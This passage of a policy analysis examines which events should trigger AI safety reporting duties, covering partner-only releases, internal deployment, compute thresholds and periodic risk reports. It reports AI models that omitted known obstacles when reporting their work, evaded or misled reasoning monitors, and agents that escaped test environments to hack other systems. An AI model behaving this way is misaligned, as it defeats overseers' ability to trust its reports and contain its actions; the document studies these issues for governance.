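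OpenAI handled publication better than it had for deep research. It published a system card for the preview, when only the partners had access, and a second card for the wider launch. In both, it rated all three models in the family High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, and below High for AI self-improvement. Customers who got access at the wider launch could therefore have read the main findings before they could use the models.

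In July the government seemed to go further than the order, which only has developers "collaborate" with it in selecting partners. CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were choosing which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and a White House official told it that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

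The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step had created one. He thought OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He was more worried that officials could use their discretion in secret, for example by giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor's through.

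The complaint extends beyond the president's opponents. On the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime.

The government can stop a launch, and has done so, but it is less clear that every launch now needs its permission. OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organisations first, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get access within days. Companies also stage launches for their own reasons, so a short first stage is weak evidence that the company needed permission.

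In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter a great deal in Europe, where Britain's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation for early access and the European Commission has had the power since August to evaluate models itself. If the framework forbids sharing before an American launch, a company might have to choose between American and European authorities.

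The framework may also specify whether an agent built on a covered model needs the same clearance as the model. Companies that have read the framework presumably know, but their customers have only the order, which doesn't cover this.

### Three ways to use a model that isn't on general sale

| Model | Who had access | What came out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A non-public Anthropic model | Physical Superintelligence, a startup, through its research system | A mathematical proof, early November |
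| Gemini 4 Carbon | Users whom Google selected | Independent benchmark scores, 28 October |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved users at organisations that OpenAI had vetted | An addendum to a system card, 30 October |

Physical Superintelligence used its model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than a classical computer needs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean certified the proof. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through and understood it.

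Someone who uses the theorem doesn't need to know anything about the model, because Lean has checked the argument. But the startup let an AI system work for days, so it would want to know how often the model cheats on tasks or does things it has been told not to do.

The startup could have looked this up if "non-public" meant one of the Mythos models, which Anthropic restricted to approved users but covered in published system cards. The term may instead mean a research model with no card. In that case, whether California required a report would probably depend on the law's exception for evaluating a model. Anthropic could say it was testing the model's mathematical ability, although the startup clearly wanted the theorem.

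Anthropic's own staff did something similar that month without involving an outsider. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that one of the company's mathematicians had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after working with an unreleased research version of Claude. Under California's definition, this is internal use and doesn't require a report on the model. The two events must have looked much the same to mathematicians elsewhere, since each proof came from a model they couldn't use.

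Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model ability while only selected users could try it. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts it nine points above Google's previous model. The scores show that Carbon was at the frontier, which matters because some rules, such as the White House commitments, apply only to models better than the rest. They don't measure how easily a hostile web page can hijack Carbon or how much it would help someone build a weapon.

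Artificial Analysis was testing Carbon, so California's exception for evaluation fits that company well. It is less clear whether the exception covers the selected users who also had access. If they were doing their own work with Carbon, and its training passed the law's threshold, Google had to publish a report by the day the first of them got access. In that case, Google could not hold back the summary of catastrophic risks until general availability, though it had waited until then to publish the full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

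GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's series of models for biology and drug discovery. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as a research preview open to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. On 11 September, OpenAI announced in an update to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) that the series was leaving the preview and would be available worldwide to eligible organisations, with published prices from 5 October. On 15 October, OpenAI added a plan with sponsored access for academic laboratories.

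Even so, an organisation with a business agreement has to apply to use GPT-Rosalind, and buying a subscription "does not automatically" bring access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The product is finished and on sale around the world, but it may never become generally available, meaning open to any customer. A company that had promised a report at general availability could sell such a product for years without having to publish one.

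OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) anyway. It has sections on the model's benefits for science, its biological and chemical risks, its hacking ability and its capacity for AI self-improvement. One of the biology tests concerns whether coronaviruses can enter human cells. The addendum also lists "trust-based access", OpenAI's vetting of customers, among the safeguards, so readers would know that a safeguard had gone if OpenAI ever dropped the vetting.

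A short system card is easier to defend for GPT-Rosalind than it would have been for deep research. OpenAI trained the 5.5 version of GPT-Rosalind from GPT-5.5 and found the two comparable outside biology, so it left the non-biology results out of the card. Deep research was released before the general model it was based on, so OpenAI had no earlier card to refer to.

### What companies publish about internal use

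OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a separate section on internal deployment. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI had been using both new models internally, under controls similar to those for external use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, also had a section on internal deployment, which was less than a page long.

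It is good that OpenAI includes these sections, but staff had already been using the models by the time the card came out, and a model that OpenAI never sells might never get a card. The timing matters more for GPT-6.2 than for older models. OpenAI found that the new Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew of when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings would worry a company using the model to do its own research.

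OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra "the first model we are deploying externally" to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement. This wording leaves open whether a model used only by staff had reached it earlier. OpenAI also reports in the model's card that it strengthened its internal security against human misuse and "unauthorized, misaligned model behavior".

A week later Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that these models were far stronger than any on sale and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some said the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training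 new models.

The sources were anonymous, and Axios doesn't report test results that show how serious the problem is. But the companies didn't dismiss the concern. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

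In one proposal from the Axios report, companies could keep their best models in-house and let outsiders use them only through products for science, mathematics or business. Deep research was an early example of this, but OpenAI released the model behind it after 73 days. Under the new proposal, a developer might never release such models, so a customer could depend for years on a series of models that the developer never offered under their own names.

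European and Californian rules would still apply in most such cases, because both cover a model that outsiders use inside a product. They would have much less effect if a company sold only the model's results, such as a proof or a drug design, because no customer would be using the model. The company could try many ideas with a model that regulators knew little about, and publish the few that worked.

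There is a good safety argument for selling products or results instead of access to the model. A customer who receives only a result, such as a proof, can't use the model for hacking, and a narrow product is easier to monitor than an open programming interface. But the concerns employees described to Axios were largely about control inside the company, which limits on customers don't address.

### When a model in testing breaks into someone else's computers

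The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

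The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. The companies can argue that they were testing inside a simulated environment and that nobody intended the agents to leave it. This is a strong argument based on the Act's wording. The Commission might answer that the exemption protects the test, and that breaking into another company's computers was not part of it. That seems closer to the purpose of the exemption, which is to let companies experiment before their models affect anyone else. But the text exempts a testing "activity" and doesn't end the exemption if the activity goes wrong.

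The Commission may have an easier argument based on which models were involved. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that an unreleased research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol had both taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had begun offering Sol to partners on 26 June. If it had already placed Sol on the EU market when the agents escaped, Sol can't qualify for an exemption that ends when a model is placed on the market. The date of the incident and the location of the first European customer could therefore decide the part of the case about Sol.

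The prototype might not be exempt either. The Commission counts models from the same pretraining run as one model. If the prototype shared a run with a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could say that the prototype was on the market too, even though no customer had used it. This would go well beyond the ordinary meaning of "on the market", and the companies would surely contest it.

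The exemption is most likely to apply if the prototype came from a new training run. OpenAI would still have had to obey other EU law during its research, including the laws against hacking, because the exemption applies only to the AI Act. But it might not have had to send the AI Office a model report, since it had not placed the prototype on the market. The Commission gained its power to fine these companies only on 2 August, after OpenAI's disclosure, so OpenAI may argue about the timing even if it loses on the exemption.

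## Proposals to tie duties to something other than release

Researchers and AI companies have proposed at least six other triggers for safety duties. In the invented example from the first section, the company finished pretraining on day 0, gave its staff the model on day 60, sold an agent built on it from day 90 and made the model generally available on day 160. Suppose also that the model passed a computing threshold during pretraining and that the company published its last periodic report on day 30. If a law used only one trigger, the company would owe roughly the following.

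| Trigger | Day 60, staff use | Day 90, paid agent | Day 160, general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access | Nothing | A report on the model | Nothing, unless the law requires updates |
| Staff use | Tests and a confidential report | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| A threshold in training | Nothing new, as the duty began before day 0 | Nothing new | Nothing new, unless more training crosses another threshold |
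| Size of the company | Standing duties only | Standing duties only | Standing duties only |
| A report every six months | Nothing until day 210 | Nothing until day 210 | Nothing until day 210 |
| A document for each product | Nothing, unless staff tools count | A document on the agent | A document on the new product |
| General availability | Nothing | Nothing | A report on the model |

### First outside access

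Lawmakers could easily adopt this trigger because California and the EU already have similar ones. A company couldn't postpone the duty by charging $200 a month, calling the model experimental or selling only an agent built on it. Customers would get the report on the day they start using the model.

"Outside access of any kind" includes access for testers, so a strict rule would require the report before testers had any findings to include. But an exemption as loose as California's might cover a preview for hundreds of businesses.

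A narrower exemption could depend on what outsiders may do with the model's answers. It would treat people as testers if they may only report what they find, and as customers if they may use the answers in their own work, whether or not they pay. Anthropic's Glasswing partners would be customers, and so would the programmers who connected OpenRouter's unnamed models to their own projects. Visitors to LMArena are harder to classify, since nothing stops them from copying a useful answer.

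Even a well-drafted version would miss a model that no outsider uses, including one whose developer sells only its results.

### Use by the company's own staff

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety duties should begin before a model's release. While a model is still inside the company, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can act on aims nobody intended.

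In the Apollo Research report *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their best systems in-house, possibly for as long as they use them. A company that automates its own research can pull further ahead of its competitors and has little reason to show them how. The researchers worry most that a model with hidden aims could do a company's AI research undetected while gaining access to more and more resources, or that a company could gather, unseen, enough power to disrupt democratic government.

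The version that staff use may also be riskier than the one on sale. Kwon and Casper note that companies often remove refusals and filters for their own staff, and may let the model change code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. A regulator would learn little about this internal setup from testing the public product. Kwon and Casper also argue that the public should care about internal use even if every product on sale is safe, because companies use their internal models to build the next products.

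Stix and colleagues propose that companies test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own) before staff use it, and decide who may use it and for what. A dedicated board would oversee these decisions. Companies would also write a system card before internal use, but share it only with cleared staff and government agencies. In exchange, a government might offer access to energy or better security.

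Some of these proposals may not need new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than a public or commercial release. A legislature could therefore sometimes settle whether a law covers unreleased models by clarifying its definition of "deploy".

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in how current rules deal with internal use. First, the rules don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment. Second, to comply, companies assess a model at fixed points, although it may change continuously. Third, regulators can't find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do.

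A new law triggered by staff use would run into the same problems. The first seems manageable, at least for widespread use, since Anthropic could name the day it opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff. A law could use that kind of event as its trigger and ignore earlier use by a handful of researchers.

The second is harder because, although customers want a stable product, a company can retrain an internal model every week. A report from day 60 might not describe the model staff were using on day 80. A law would need a rule on updates, and that rule would leave as much room for argument as the EU's does.

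The lack of information is the most serious problem, because a regulator can't enforce a deadline that depends on an event it can't see. Kwon and Casper call this circular, since oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. They point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins. A government could similarly place inspectors at AI companies, but it would need many skilled staff, and the companies would have to give up considerable secrecy.

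### A threshold reached in training

A computing threshold can take effect even earlier, and nobody has to decide what counts as use. A company must plan and pay for a large training run, so it can notify a regulator before the run begins, as EU law already requires.

But the amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, since distillation and post-training can add much ability with little extra computing. Anthropic tried to allow for this in an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy by deciding, in October 2024, to assess its models fully after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computing, so doubling both the computing and the efficiency of the methods counts as a fourfold rise.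 Effective compute is a better measure, but outsiders can't check it because only the company knows how efficient its methods are.

A capability threshold deals with the danger more directly. But a company has to test a model to learn whether it has crossed the threshold, so the rule still needs an earlier event to trigger the tests.

It is also hard to say where the line is. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing and efficiency would normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain.

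Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Outside reviewers may also disagree with the company about whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A court would have trouble fining a company over a threshold when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it.

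The best way to handle uncertain thresholds is to attach only light duties to them. Anthropic suggests it might make sense to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter requirements. A company could then notify a regulator when a test score passed a set number, even if nobody was sure what the score meant.

### Duties on the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI instead of particular models. The rules would cover companies based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank as a whole instead of approving each loan.

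This approach avoids most of the arguments in the earlier cases. Because the company's duties cover everything it does with its models, including using them internally and protecting their weights, it doesn't matter whether the model in deep research was the same as o3, or whether Anthropic had "released" Mythos Preview. Small developers are exempt, even if they train an unusual model.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can review a company this way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment covered a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, so METR didn't have to wait for a launch. But all four companies volunteered, and a company with something to hide might decline to take part.

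One objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a larger one. A legislator could add a capability threshold for companies below the spending limit, but defining one would again be difficult.

Company-wide duties can also be weak in practice. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its scaling policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Some flexibility is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but a law that lets companies write their own procedures achieves very little if those procedures are loose.

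A company's size doesn't determine when it should report either, so the subscribers would still need a rule requiring the company to tell them something by day 90.

### Reports at fixed intervals

Under version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a date it chooses, up to 30 days before publication. The report must also cover internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose much greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in an earlier report. These include, at a minimum, any model that does large-scale research without human involvement.

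A duty to report by a fixed date is easy to enforce, and a company can't move the date by relabelling a product. Periodic reports can also cover models that would never get a system card. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on how the company treats unreleased models and on the review it holds before internal deployment. One of the main models covered, "Model 2", was available only inside the company and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

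The report also covers Anthropic's lapses, which might not fit into a card about one model. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, they include a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run in which the company trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

The main objection is that a company could launch a product, and even release the model behind it, between reports. If the invented company published on day 30 and then took the full six months, its next report would come out on day 210. By then, subscribers would have had the agent for 120 days and everyone else would have had the model for 50. Shorter intervals have a drawback too. Anthropic used to test every three months but found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of improving the tests. Anthropic (2026) also admitted that it had finished one round three days late,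 and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The states' quarterly summaries of internal use could have the same problem.

Anthropic's policy partly fills the gap. It requires the company to publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a "significantly more capable" model, and also within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. If the invented company followed this policy and made such a determination on day 60, the analysis would be due by day 90, the day the agent launched.

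Release is still a trigger in this policy, so it is unclear whether partner-only models like Mythos Preview count, though the duty for internal models might cover them if staff use them too. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as "significantly" more capable or more risky.

#### How good the reports are

METR has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to prove much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests.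 It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

The October review covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act on harmful aims in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from the July models was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This should worry anyone who relies on the reports, because Anthropic is working to increase the models' abilities.

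The reviewers had the company's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only the public version might have been too reassured.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. To its credit, it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a legal duty shouldn't depend on the goodwill of the company under review.

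METR's second project that autumn examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much more access this time but could publish less of what it saw. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list much of the evidence it couldn't discuss. A public report probably can't do much better when trade secrets are involved, which is a good reason to give a regulator the full version.

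Reports at fixed intervals gave outside reviewers something to check, and the reviewers found faults. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report both covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits a lot of important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it. A law could require outside review of every report.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She writes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is still young. If she is right, more frequent reports and more auditors won't help much until people agree on what a report has to show. Her objection applies equally to system cards published at launch, so it doesn't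 favour one trigger over another.

A company can also publish on time but achieve little. Anthropic's policy requires a public roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

### A document for each product

Some risks exist only in the finished product. For example, a model without a browser can't follow instructions hidden in a web page, but a research agent built on it can. A rule could therefore require a safety document for every product, including agents, whether or not the underlying model has been released.

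Few developers voluntarily publish system cards for their agents. Researchers from Cambridge, MIT and other universities examined 30 widely used agents for the *2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only four had their own system cards. For 25 of the 30, the developers had disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Some developers have published more since then, but the count suggests that agents rarely get their own system card even when the underlying model has one.

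Critics usually object that this would create too much paperwork for small companies, since thousands of them build products on other companies' models and change those products every week. Most could write a short document that covered only what they had added and referred readers to the model's card for the rest. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-Rosalind.

An unreleased model may have no card for the short document to refer to, and the document would then leave out how the model behaves and what dangerous help it can give. A company that sells an agent built on its own unreleased model would have to cover the model in the agent's document, as OpenAI did in the deep research card. A company that builds a product on another developer's unreleased model, as Microsoft did with Bing, would need the information from that developer. A duty to document products therefore works for products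 built on unreleased models only if the developer must also report on the model.

### The case for keeping release

A regulator can see a release and prove its date in court with the launch post alone. Kwon and Casper list the signals that products on the market generate, including users' complaints, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Most of the other triggers depend on facts in the company's own records, such as when staff began using a model or how much computing went into it, and a dishonest company could misreport them.

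Safety is also an argument for starting duties at general availability. Limited access reduces misuse and lets a company learn before a wider launch, as Anthropic did between Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. Companies may skip that stage if every duty begins when the first partner gets access.

Mythos Preview is also evidence against this argument. Anthropic published a full card on the day its partners got access and still kept the model off general sale, so the work of producing a card evidently doesn't always make a limited release unattractive. This one case doesn't prove much about other companies, because Anthropic was already inclined to publish.

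The argument from visibility also supports an earlier trigger. A paid agent has a launch post and a price, so a regulator can date its launch as easily as a model's general availability. But the regulator can't see which model the agent runs on. Microsoft didn't tell Bing's users which model it ran on for five weeks, and a rule based on first outside access would have to make the company disclose the model, at least in confidence. Private partner programmes are harder to date, because a company can sign up a partner without telling anyone.
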